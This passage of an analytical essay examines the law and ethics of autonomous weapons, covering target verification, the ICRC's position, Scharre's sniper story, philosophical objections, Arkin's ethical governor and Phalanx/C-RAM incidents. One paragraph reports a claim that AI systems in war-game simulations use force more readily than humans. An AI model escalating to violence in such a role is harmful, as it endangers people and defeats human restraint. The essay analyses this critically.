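Its staff first gather information, perhaps from aerial photographs and intercepted radio messages. They then assess its reliability by asking whether the photographs are recent and whether the enemy might have planted the messages. In the next step, legal characterisation, they decide that the launcher is a military objective and that no other rule forbids attacking it. In the last step, which Sari calls individuation, somebody confirms just before the strike that the object in the sights is the same launcher, and not a lorry that has since parked in its place.

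NATO spreads these tasks over a long procedure. Lawyers and commanders approve a target from an intelligence file, sometimes weeks before anyone attacks it. Only the last step, which NATO calls positive identification, matches the file to a real object.

Sari argues that the duty applies to that real object, not to its category. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and he finds the same reading in military manuals and court judgments. In a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. A claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In another case, its appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the kind of area they took place in. Likewise, the fact that rocket launchers in general are lawful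 targets does not show that the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher.

The duty also continues until the attack begins. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. But the duty only requires effort. Governments negotiating the treaty rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective, because they thought it unrealistic. An army that strikes the wrong vehicle after doing everything feasible to check has therefore not necessarily broken this rule.

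### A radar hunter and a bomb that recognises vehicles

Sari compares two configurations based on real Israeli weapons to see how people and machines might share these four tasks. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies to a chosen area and circles there in search of radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on one that matches, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. It can search for two and a half hours, and its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is.

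Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets in camera images. The operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari instead imagines the weapon searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranking those it finds and choosing between them. This use is partly hypothetical, because Rafael had described the automatic choice of a substitute target only as a possible future addition.

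| Part of the duty | Harpy | Freer version of the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon searches for radar signals | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches for vehicles with a camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the confidence required; the weapon compares signals with the library | People set the confidence required; the weapon compares images with features it has learned |
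| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch which types of vehicle are lawful targets |
| Individuation | The weapon settles on one radar and strikes at once | The weapon chooses one vehicle, follows it and confirms the match before striking |

Sari thinks the Harpy does little of the work of identifying targets, because the signal it homes in on is the same feature that defines its target category. The SPICE-250 has more latitude. It relies on learned features of a vehicle's appearance, so its choices are only as good as the match between those features and the legal category. It must also track the same vehicle from detection to impact. If it kept learning and adjusted its own target profiles, it would begin to change the definition that people had approved.

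Sari may overstate how simple the Harpy's task is. The radar signal it detects is also a proxy, because a signature can identify a model of radar without showing who owns it. Two countries at war may have bought the same model, and so may an uninvolved neighbour. The signal also cannot show whether there is a clinic next to the radar. The task is as simple as Sari suggests only if the army already knows who operates such radars in the area and what stands near them.

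With both weapons, the user cannot single out a target at launch, because the weapon has not yet found one. Sari concludes that people cannot fully meet the duty to verify targets when they activate an autonomous weapon. The same goes for proportionality, since nobody can compare the military advantage with the harm to civilians before there is a particular target in a particular place.

He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send what it detects to people who then make the remaining judgements, although this would slow the weapon down. The army could leave those judgements to the weapon, but he reports near-universal agreement that present AI is not sophisticated enough to assess proportionality. Or the army could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. Even that rule would be hard to apply to civilian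 property, because a strike almost anywhere could damage some.

### Whether a machine may make the legal assessment

The ICRC starts from the same difficulty but reaches a different conclusion. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make these judgments beforehand. The ICRC points out that the treaty addresses some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and argues that these people remain accountable for their decisions.

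Sari replies that this position is inconsistent. If only people may verify a target, and they must finish before launch, they can never complete the part that concerns the particular object, so every weapon that finds its own targets would be unlawful. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept that conclusion, but the ICRC would still permit some of these weapons. Sari would therefore drop the claim that legal assessments can never be delegated. He reads the treaty as placing the duty on people without restricting what instruments they use. He also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones, because a weapon that compares a signal with a library is already assessing the reliability of information, which is part of the legal duty.

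The ICRC could answer that a commander doesn't need to know which object her weapon will hit if she has verified all the candidates. For example, she might know that every ship in a closed bay is an enemy warship. But this works only if she knows everything in the area, and by then she has almost chosen the targets herself. Under the June 2026 draft from the UN expert group's chair, a system is not autonomous if its users determine the "specific target or group of targets", so she is arguably not using an autonomous weapon. Sari's objection still stands for a weapon sent to search an area whose contents she does not know.

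Sari's argument is weakest on doubt. He says a weapon that holds its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level is applying the rule that doubtful cases count as civilian. But that confidence measures only how closely an object fits the profile, so the flour lorry could score as highly as a troop carrier, just as the friendly jet scored as highly as a missile. Sari treats this kind of problem as a question of whether the programming is adequate. If he is right, a great deal depends on the programming.

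Sari would still require people to take part if they could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. But he would let a machine carry out all four parts of the duty if it could do so well enough and if the military disadvantage of waiting for a person would far outweigh the added protection. He and the ICRC would disagree most sharply about a future weapon that recognised surrender as reliably as a good soldier does. Sari's test would allow an army to rely on it, whereas the ICRC would still require a person to determine whether the attack was lawful.

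Governments have not settled the matter. The June 2026 draft calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, this could mean either that a person must be accountable for the assessment or that a person must carry it out.

### Targets that are military by nature

Much of this difficulty disappears when the target is an incoming missile, which has no civilian use, cannot surrender and has nobody on board. The ICRC distinguishes between objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars, tanks and warships, and those that become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A missile's legal status is unlikely to change between the weapon's activation and its strike, whereas a requisitioned car may go back to its owner that afternoon. The ICRC says armies today typically use autonomous weapons only against targets that are military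 by nature.

This is a good reply to the claim that sensor data can never support a lawful attack. For the warship's gun, it reduces the legal question to whether the object is a missile. Missiles are "military by nature", but the system must still use sensor data to determine whether a particular object is one, and it can be wrong. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado aircraft after misidentifying it as an incoming missile.

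Other military objects require more judgement. The ICRC thinks a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the sound, shape and course of a particular type of enemy submarine. A tank is also fairly distinctive, but its crew may be trying to surrender, or may have abandoned it in a ditch where destroying it would gain nothing. The ICRC sees a high risk that a weapon targeting utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers will strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The soldiers' trucks may be lawful targets because of who is using them, which cannot be determined from the trucks' shape.

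People are the hardest targets to specify. In the ICRC's view, an army that used large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury might violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because the weapons' target profiles would have to cover every way a person might show that they are surrendering or badly hurt.

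## The view that killing requires moral judgement a machine lacks

Many critics of autonomous weapons would want to forbid even a weapon that recognised every surrender, disabling wound and civilian, and never attacked anyone whom the law protects. They think a good soldier does more than pick out lawful targets. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call an objection "deontological" if it counts against a weapon even when that weapon would achieve a just aim with the fewest casualties. Better sensors and threat definitions cannot answer such an objection.

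### A girl with two goats

In the spring of 2004 Paul Scharre, who later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was a sniper in an American team on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. The team was looking for routes that Taliban fighters used to cross. At daybreak a farmer noticed the soldiers behind their rocks. A girl of about five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers, often glancing at them. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the herding was an unconvincing ruse and that she was spotting for the fighters. After she left, the fighters arrived and a firefight followed. The noise brought out the whole village, and the team had to radio for a force to extract them.

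Scharre says killing her would have been legal, because the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants and she was taking part in hostilities. But when the soldiers discussed what they would do differently next time, the idea of shooting her "didn't even come up". Scharre told Freethink, an online magazine, that a robot programmed to comply perfectly with the laws of war would have killed her.

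That depends partly on what the robot could detect. In the book, the soldiers heard a chirping noise, took it for the girl whistling to her goats, and realised only later that she had been carrying a radio. In a Stanford News (2019) report on a talk by Scharre, they realised soon after spotting her that she was using one. The difference matters because the law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. A cautious robot whose only evidence was her suspicious walk might have spared her. A receiver that picked up her transmissions would have given it the evidence it lacked, so a better sensor could have made her death more likely.

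The law may also protect the girl more than Scharre allows. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) points out that even against a lawful target, armies may use only the force they need for a legitimate military purpose. If moving to another position would have been enough, killing her might have been unlawful.

More importantly, the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. A robot that never fired at anybody would comply with it. Scharre's robot shoots the girl only because somebody has told it to attack everyone the law allows it to attack. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law review article, uses this distinction to argue that the human capacity to hold back when the law would allow killing is central to how the law regulates war. It argues that this counts against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do.

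### What the rule would have needed to say

The rule "never fire on a child" would have saved the girl. But no sensor measures age, so the designers would have to use a proxy such as height, and the weapon would then spare short adults and shoot tall twelve-year-olds. Even if it could read everyone's age exactly, the rule would stop it from firing at a fourteen-year-old boy aiming a rocket at a crowded bus, though soldiers who would never have considered shooting the girl might well shoot him.

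The designers could add "unless the child is about to cause someone's death". That would again allow the machine to kill the girl, since her reports could have got the whole team killed. They could limit the exception to children holding a weapon, which would protect her but also protect a child carrying a bomb in a school bag into a clinic. They might then allow force against any child if there is no other way to prevent a death. This is close to what a decent soldier would say, but a machine can't apply it without working out what the alternatives are. On the mountain, the alternatives included shouting at the girl, moving, calling for help early, and accepting the risk of a fight.

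The sequence resembles Smith's factoring program, where each new condition excluded one unwanted answer and let in another. An army could end the sequence at any point, though, by accepting some wrong results. Commanders often forbid their troops to do things that the law allows, and they could have a weapon set never to fire at anyone who might be a child. The weapon would then correctly spare the girl but wrongly spare the boy with the rocket, which some armies might find acceptable. So Scharre's story shows that the law of war is not a sufficient specification of when to kill, but leaves open whether another specification could be.

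### The argument that morality cannot be codified

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued for that stronger claim in 2015. A blog post about their paper, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out the argument like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
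2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

They spend most of their effort on the second premise, relying on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would inevitably turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement rests on general principles at all. Other philosophers keep the principles but say that people need judgement to apply them. "Use no more force than necessary" is a sound principle, but it doesn't tell a soldier how much force is necessary in a particular situation. If that is right, nobody can build judgement out of principles, because the principles are useless to someone who doesn't already have judgement.

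The first premise gets much less support. The three philosophers cite Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence. He held that a computer must work from a list of separate instructions, and that no such list could contain all the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machine learning avoids this problem, because a machine can generalise from sample cases without anyone stating the principles it arrives at.

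This reply shows that "codifiable" is ambiguous. A trained program runs on exact instructions, which somebody could in principle print out, but the printout would consist of millions of numbers and contain nothing McDowell would recognise as a moral code. The same may be true of people. If a brain follows the laws of physics, a complete description of its cells would also be exact, but it would not turn ethics into a list of rules. The argument works only if a machine cannot judge well unless somebody can state the principles, and the fact that computers follow instructions does not establish that.

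The philosophers insist that their claims, if correct, hold for every future machine, however technology advances, but they admit the claims could be false. The blogger says he wouldn't bet his life on the second premise, and thinks predictions about what AI can never do tend to fail.

Another reply accepts that machines lack moral judgement but denies that this matters. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes Burri, who holds that a weapon does not need to deliberate about morality if a conscientious commander sends it only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. The commander does the moral thinking in advance. This works well in deep water where every large metal object is an enemy submarine, but on the mountain the commander would have had to foresee that the enemy would send a small child.

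### What language models add

Large language models give the reply from machine learning some practical support. Their developers give them some written principles, but most of their ability to handle moral questions comes from training on examples of human writing. Given a written description of the girl and her goats, a current model would very probably advise against shooting, which is the right answer, without needing an exhaustive list of principles. It might mention her age, the likelihood that adults had sent her, and the option of moving.

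It would also be weak evidence of judgement, because Scharre's story has been in print since 2018 and a model may simply have learned the accepted verdict. A serious test would use new cases, but whoever wrote them would already have made much of the moral judgement by choosing which facts to include. The description "a girl of five or six with two goats" gives the facts that matter and omits thousands that don't, such as the colour of the rocks. A weapon on the mountain would have to infer from images, heat and radio signals that the small warm shape was a child whom somebody had probably sent.

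The number of cases also limits what a test can establish. Suppose researchers write 300 new dilemmas and the model gets every one right. A model with a 1 per cent error rate would still achieve that perfect score about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The researchers could not confidently rule out that error rate, which would mean about 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 real encounters. The calculation also assumes that real encounters resemble the written ones, whereas McDowell's claim is about cases that nobody thought to write down.

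Researchers also need a way to tell whether the model's judgements are correct. If they score the model by its agreement with a panel of people, a high score shows that it predicts what those people would say. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether they are right, and on the hardest cases the panel members will disagree.

A model's answers to questions about a dilemma may not match its choices when it plays a part in one. In a simulated crisis, researchers typically give the model the role of a government, describe a confrontation and offer it a range of moves, from talks to nuclear attack. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation with Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, who both worked on nuclear arms control for the US government, includes the claim that AI systems in war-game simulations are quicker to use force than humans. If that holds up, humane answers to questions are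 not good evidence that a model will act with restraint.

Such games are limited evidence, because a model's choices may depend on whether the designers instruct it to win, which moves they offer, and whether the game penalises deaths. Human players know that nobody will die, so their restraint or aggression is a poor guide to what they would do in a real crisis. Comparing them with models is fair only if both get the same briefing. Although the results cannot show how a model would behave when connected to real weapons, they can show whether its choices stay the same when researchers reword the briefing or reorder the options without changing anything morally important. If its choices change, the model lacks the consistency that any account of good judgement would require.

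Even if the models improved until they passed every such test, a military would face a new difficulty. A weapon able to set aside its instructions when following them would be wrong could also set them aside when following them would not be wrong. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. Those restrictions also help a commander predict what a weapon will do. The ICRC's report warns that learning systems are already hard to predict, and that if a weapon kept learning after its tests, the results would no longer mean much.

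### The argument from the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would apply even to a machine whose moral decisions were as good as a person's. In their view, people who kill in war must do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is an enemy combatant whose defeat serves a just cause. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Machines have no beliefs or desires, so a machine that kills the right person still does not kill him for the right reason.

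The first premise has a long history. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about the state of mind in which a soldier fights. The three philosophers also appeal to intuition by imagining two soldiers. One is a racist who joins the army to kill members of another group but attacks only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath whom moral considerations do not move at all. Most people would be uneasy about both, even if neither ever broke a rule, and more uneasy about a government that recruited sociopaths as a matter of policy. The philosophers think deploying autonomous weapons is like adopting that policy.

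One reply is that a guided missile has no reasons either, but nobody objects to it on that ground because the person who launched it had reasons, and the commander who activates an autonomous weapon could supply them in the same way. The best answer, given in the ICRC's report, is that someone who fires a guided missile has chosen a particular vehicle, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has approved only a description. Her reasons concern vehicles of that type and may not apply to the one the weapon destroys.

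That difference is real, but older weapons make it less clear. A gunner who shells a crossroads has reasons for firing at the place, but not at each person crossing it. A soldier who lays a mine knows even less about its victim. A new mine that could tell soldiers from civilians, and exploded only under soldiers, would be a particular problem for the argument. The philosophers accept that their objection applies to this mine and not to the old kind that kills anyone, because only the new one selects its victims. They avoid recommending the old mine by saying that the objection is one of several moral considerations, and that civilian lives could outweigh it here.

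If the objection can be outweighed, error rates matter. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and makes mistakes of fact. A machine with no moral reasons selects the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would hit 15 more wrong targets than the machine. Anyone who still prefers the soldier must think that his having the right reasons justifies those 15 extra wrongful attacks. Few people would accept that, although the figures are invented and whether machines really would make fewer errors is a separate dispute.

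Skerker and colleagues point out that the argument can also favour machines, because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act out of hatred or revenge either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) concludes that it is morally better to deploy a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason than regular troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

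The strength of this reply depends on why motives matter. If bad motives are bad mainly because they lead to cruelty and murder, a machine without motives is clearly better than the racist soldier, but it is no better than the sociopath if killing without any regard for the victim is itself wrong. The first explanation seems to cover most of what people fear in a racist soldier, but it doesn't fully explain the unease about a sociopath who follows every rule. The argument therefore keeps some force, though not enough to decide the matter by itself.

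### The argument from discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) make a legal argument for requiring judgement in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*. They start from the premise that in modern war, states exercise executive power against individuals. In ordinary government, officials with such power must exercise discretion. A licensing officer, for example, may follow a policy but must be willing to consider whether an applicant's case is an exception. If the same duty applies in war, a state that lets a program settle in advance whom to kill has failed to consider the person it kills. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful, no matter how accurately the weapons distinguish soldiers from civilians.

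The argument closely fits the case of the girl on the mountain. An official in an office might have written a sensible rule that anyone who circles a concealed position while transmitting by radio is taking part in hostilities. The official would have had no reason to consider whether to shoot a five-year-old, and with an autonomous weapon nobody else would have considered it either.

Scharre does not think existing law contains this duty. In *Army of None* (2018), a public Carnegie Council talk about his book, he said that the laws of war do not require a human to make targeting decisions. He said they regulate effects, such as whether an attack is aimed at civilians or harms them disproportionately. Lieblich and Benvenisti present their approach as a new way of looking at war. A government could accept the duty for its own licensing officers but deny that it owes enemy soldiers in battle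 the same consideration.

They would have a good response if discretion could only save lives. The law of war sets an upper limit on killing, so a soldier can use her discretion lawfully only to spare people the rules allow her to shoot. In practice, though, the freedom that lets one soldier spare the girl also lets another break the rules, so whether discretion saves lives overall depends on how soldiers behave.

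### The argument from dignity

The ICRC also says in its report that it matters how people die in war, as well as whether they do, and that letting a machine effectively make the decision undermines the dignity even of lawful targets. Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that such weapons turn people into "zeros and ones" because the program cannot consider whether there is another way out. A weapon could be highly predictable and reliable in attacking combatants and still be open to this objection.

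A separate argument in the report is that people establish moral responsibility by giving reasons for what they do. If a dead soldier's family asked why the weapon killed him, the army could say that he matched the target profile. That gives the cause of the attack but does not justify killing this man in those circumstances, and people need justifications to feel that others have treated them justly.

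It is harder to say exactly who fails to respect the person killed by an autonomous weapon. Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* that using such weapons fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but he acknowledges that the strongest form of his argument depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing. Skerker and colleagues turn this into a dilemma. If the robot is not a moral agent, the commander who sent it still seems to be the one who kills the target, and she can respect him as much as any artillery officer does. If the robot is a moral agent, it can respect him itself.

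They propose instead that soldiers who enter a war give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can reason about whether to kill and who understand the value of a human life. They think a robot cannot understand that value because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. A commander who sends one therefore breaks a kind of contract between soldiers. This explains why a soldier might accept death from an enemy marksman but resent it from a machine. It is much less clear that real soldiers have agreed to any such terms, especially conscripts, whose case the three philosophers leave aside. They offer the theory mainly to explain why many people find these weapons grotesque.

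The best reply to all these versions is that much ordinary killing in war is no more dignified than killing by machine. A bomber crew may never see the people below, and a soldier who dies under their bombs gets no more individual consideration than a robot's target. If machines also killed fewer bystanders, it would be odd to reject them out of respect for people. The ICRC answers that claims of lower civilian risk remain contentious without supporting evidence and vary with the setting, whereas the loss of dignity would be the same everywhere. But if bombing from a great height is also undignified, the objection applies to much more than autonomous weapons, and governments that rely on bombers are unlikely to accept it in that form.

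The objection also applies more strongly to some machines than to others. The ICRC considers the concern most acute for weapons that target people directly, and thinks it could rule those out. Human dignity is hardly at stake when the warship's gun destroys an incoming missile. But when the gun shoots down the friendly jet, it kills a pilot whom its model never represented as a person. The ICRC notes that some weapons aimed at objects can also kill the people inside them.

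### Whether soldiers show the mercy

All these arguments compare the machine with a person, and critics object that the person is idealised. Heller (2023) argues that objections to autonomous weapons assume a human soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. He applies this criticism both to arguments about dignity and sacrifice and to the claim that machines will break the law because they lack understanding and compassion.

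The story of Scharre's team is a single case, told by one of its members. The soldiers were disciplined, and nobody was shooting at them when the girl appeared. A team that had lost a friend the week before because of a child's radio report might have acted differently. *Programmed to Obey* bases its argument on soldiers' capacity for restraint beyond what the law demands. The story proves that soldiers have this capacity, but not how often they use it.

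That frequency would be difficult to establish, because armies investigate some of the killings that go wrong but have little reason to record when a soldier could lawfully have fired and chose not to. The girl walked home, and the public knows about her only because Scharre later wrote a book. If such restraint is common, replacing soldiers with machines that attack every lawful target would cause many deaths that would be missing from any count of unlawful attacks.

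## The view that well-defined machines make fewer deadly errors than people

Soldiers also kill people they had no need to kill, because they are frightened, angry or too quick to see what they expect. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in a paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017) that machines without those weaknesses could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His claim is about how often mistakes happen, so he can accept that machines have no moral judgement as long as they wrongly kill fewer people.

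### A sentry with nothing to lose

The first reason on Arkin's list is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier alone at a checkpoint may see a car approaching without slowing down. If he waits and it carries a bomb, he dies, but if he fires and it carries a family of three, they die. Leaving the bomber out of the count, a soldier who valued all these lives equally would fire only if he put the chance of a bomb above 75 per cent, and a frightened one might fire at a much lower chance. A robot in his place could wait until the car reached it, because the worst outcome would be a wrecked robot.

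The advantage shrinks when the robot is guarding people. With 20 soldiers asleep behind the checkpoint, firing is the better choice by the same calculation once the chance of a bomb passes 13 per cent, whether a person or a machine holds the gun. The same applies to a warship's gun, because it protects a crew.

Arkin also points out that robots would feel no anger or fear. People under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe. He calls this "scenario fulfillment" and thinks it contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to combine information from many distant sensors faster than any person could. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence alone might prevent some.

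All this could be true and the threat definition could still be wrong. Fear and anger played no part in the loss of the friendly jet in the warship example. Software also ignores evidence against its conclusion if its definition doesn't include that evidence, and extra sensors help only if the definition uses what they detect. Arkin offered a forecast rather than a finding. In 2017 he described the field as very early basic research and thought its use in battle was probably "a decade or two away".

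*In Defence of Combat Robots*, a 2018 opinion article in Quillette, is more combative. People controlled the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The article claims an up-to-date autonomous weapon could have identified the airliner in 50 milliseconds by sending it an electronic query. But a harmless aircraft may fail to reply to such a query, which is the same weakness the friendly code has in the warship example.

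The article's better point is that a programmer who writes a rule to shoot any armed person in enemy uniform has made the decision, and the machine only carries it out. A bad threat definition is then also a human error, which the machine repeats in every similar case.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's practical proposal is an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It is a software check between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype for a simulated drone, which could fire only if the proposed attack passed four tests:

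1. Recognition software has labelled the target, for example as an enemy convoy, with a certainty at or above a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. No prohibition applies. Some prohibitions come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the rules for that mission.
3. At least one of the commander's orders requires force against this kind of target.
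4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians and buildings within the limit for a target of that importance.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the strike because a rule prohibited attacks on cultural landmarks and the designers had classified the cemetery as a landmark. The rule did not protect the mourners themselves, so it would not have applied to a burial in an open field.

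In another, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor ruled out a release point from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It selected one that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The designers had used hypothetical values in the table of acceptable harm, and a real army would have to choose its own.

The design has merits. The governor can stop an attack but cannot start one, so a prohibition that is too broad may make the army miss a target but will not kill a civilian. Lawyers can read its rules, whereas they cannot read the millions of numbers in a trained program. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for review afterwards. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use his design.

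But the governor takes its definition of a threat from rules and recognition software. Treaties and orders forbid or require attacks on certain kinds of target, but the software has to determine whether the vehicles on the road are an enemy convoy. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that this software would one day be accurate and would report its own uncertainty. If it confidently labelled the flour lorry a troop carrier, a flawless governor could approve the strike. A proof that the governor never breaks its rules would establish only what Smith called relative consistency. Arkin also acknowledges in his UNODA paper that the rules themselves are hard to write.

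### The American case in Geneva

At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has argued more broadly that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Its working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways this could happen, and its delegation repeated them in a 2020 statement, *Agenda item 5(d)*.

Munitions could destroy or disable themselves once they had served their purpose. Software could search hours of drone video for civilians whom analysts might miss. It could also estimate a bomb's effects in minutes, where planners once needed hours or days. Weapons that find and follow their own targets could strike more accurately, so they could use smaller warheads. Robots that scout ahead of a patrol could reduce the need for soldiers to shoot back at once.

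Most of these benefits do not require a weapon to choose its target. A mine that switches itself off is safer than one that stays live for decades, but it is no better at recognising people. The paper's most famous example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. People had chosen the bridge, and the new bombs were better at hitting it. Such accuracy reduces the harm to people near a correctly chosen target, but it also makes a person targeted by mistake more likely to die.

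The CBU-105, an American cluster weapon, is a better example. Its submunitions use sensors to detect tanks and other armoured vehicles, whereas older ones scatter unguided over a wide area. Even a crude target profile can be safer than none, and an army that would otherwise use the older weapon has a good humanitarian reason to switch. But the paper only gives examples, with no count of civilian deaths with and without autonomy.

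The United States still resists any fixed standard of human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The article explains that the appropriate amount of human judgement would vary. A defence against drones might need less human input during an attack than a weapon searching for targets in a city.

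### Guns against missiles and mortar shells

Automatic defences against missiles, rockets and shells are the best practical evidence for this view, and even its opponents treat them as a special case. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, accepts that the Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that, apart from landmines, autonomous targeting began mainly at sea and in the air, which are simpler environments than land.

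The objects they shoot at are also simple. A mortar shell follows a predictable arc, as a ballistic missile does, so a computer can work out where it will land. Trophy, a system that protects tanks, fires small metal balls at an incoming munition if its computer calculates that the munition will hit the vehicle. This proxy, a predicted hit, is very close to the danger itself. A grenade on course to hit a tank will damage it no matter who fired it or why, so the system doesn't have to infer hostile intent. An aircraft is much harder to classify, because its pilot can turn away and may be someone nobody wants to kill.

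The land version of Phalanx is part of C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a system that protects military bases. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described it at an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). Operators constantly give it the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which its computer uses to work out where the gun may fire. A commander decides when to switch it on and can stop it at any time. Its rounds self-destruct in the air to reduce the damage on the ground from those that miss. The threat definition is therefore only one of several protections, and people keep supplying the system with facts that the radar can't measure.

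The crew have no time to deliberate over each shot. National Security Journal reports that a Houthi missile came within one nautical mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers that distance in about six seconds. A mortar shell with an initial upward speed of 150 metres per second is in the air for about 30 seconds, ignoring air resistance, and the radar and computer take up some of that time. The crew therefore have to decide earlier, when they switch the system on.

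A fast machine can also give people more time. The American working paper points out that soldiers at a base with C-RAM have longer to consider their response, because without shells falling on them they have less need to fire back immediately at a village where the mortar might be.

### Their record

Hall said that C-RAM had shot down missiles and mortar rounds in hundreds of attacks since 2005. A speaker at the meeting, asked about civilian casualties, said there had been no reports of "collateral-damage" incidents in 11 years. The record is impressive if complete, but it comes from the system's owner, and the published summary leaves out how many shells got through and how often the gun fired at something harmless.

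There is also almost no human performance to compare C-RAM with, because a gunner aiming by eye has very little chance of hitting a mortar shell in flight. The realistic alternative is a siren and a shelter. C-RAM's success shows that a machine can do something people can't, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine would tell a fighter from a farmer better than a soldier would.

The naval Phalanx has had accidents. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to decoy an Iraqi missile. According to *The C-RAM in action*, a forum discussion and so a weak source, the Phalanx on the nearby frigate Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was injured. If this account is right, the chaff met the Phalanx's definition of a threat.

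On 4 June 1996 an American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a practice target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri when the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the sky was clear and a boat from the ship rescued both airmen within minutes. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots and places the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed the target was about half a minute behind. The gun was supposed to shoot at the second of two fast objects on much the same course, but it shot at the first. Clearing it to fire half a minute too soon could produce the same result, so the accident might count as an error of definition or of timing.

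Leaving an automatic gun off can be worse than turning it on. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. According to Military Machine, a website about weapons, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and the crew did not activate it before both missiles hit. Human control failed to prevent these deaths, so a comparison of people with machines has to count missed threats as well as false alarms.

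These incidents cannot establish an error rate without data on how many hours Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode and how many friendly objects came within range during that time.

### Comparing people with people

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that even if an army had such figures for a new autonomous weapon, it would be a mistake to compare the machine's reliability with a soldier's. Reliability depends on the task, the place and the user. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, but a trained marine will clear the sand and still get good results. Wood would therefore compare people using autonomous weapons with people using other weapons.

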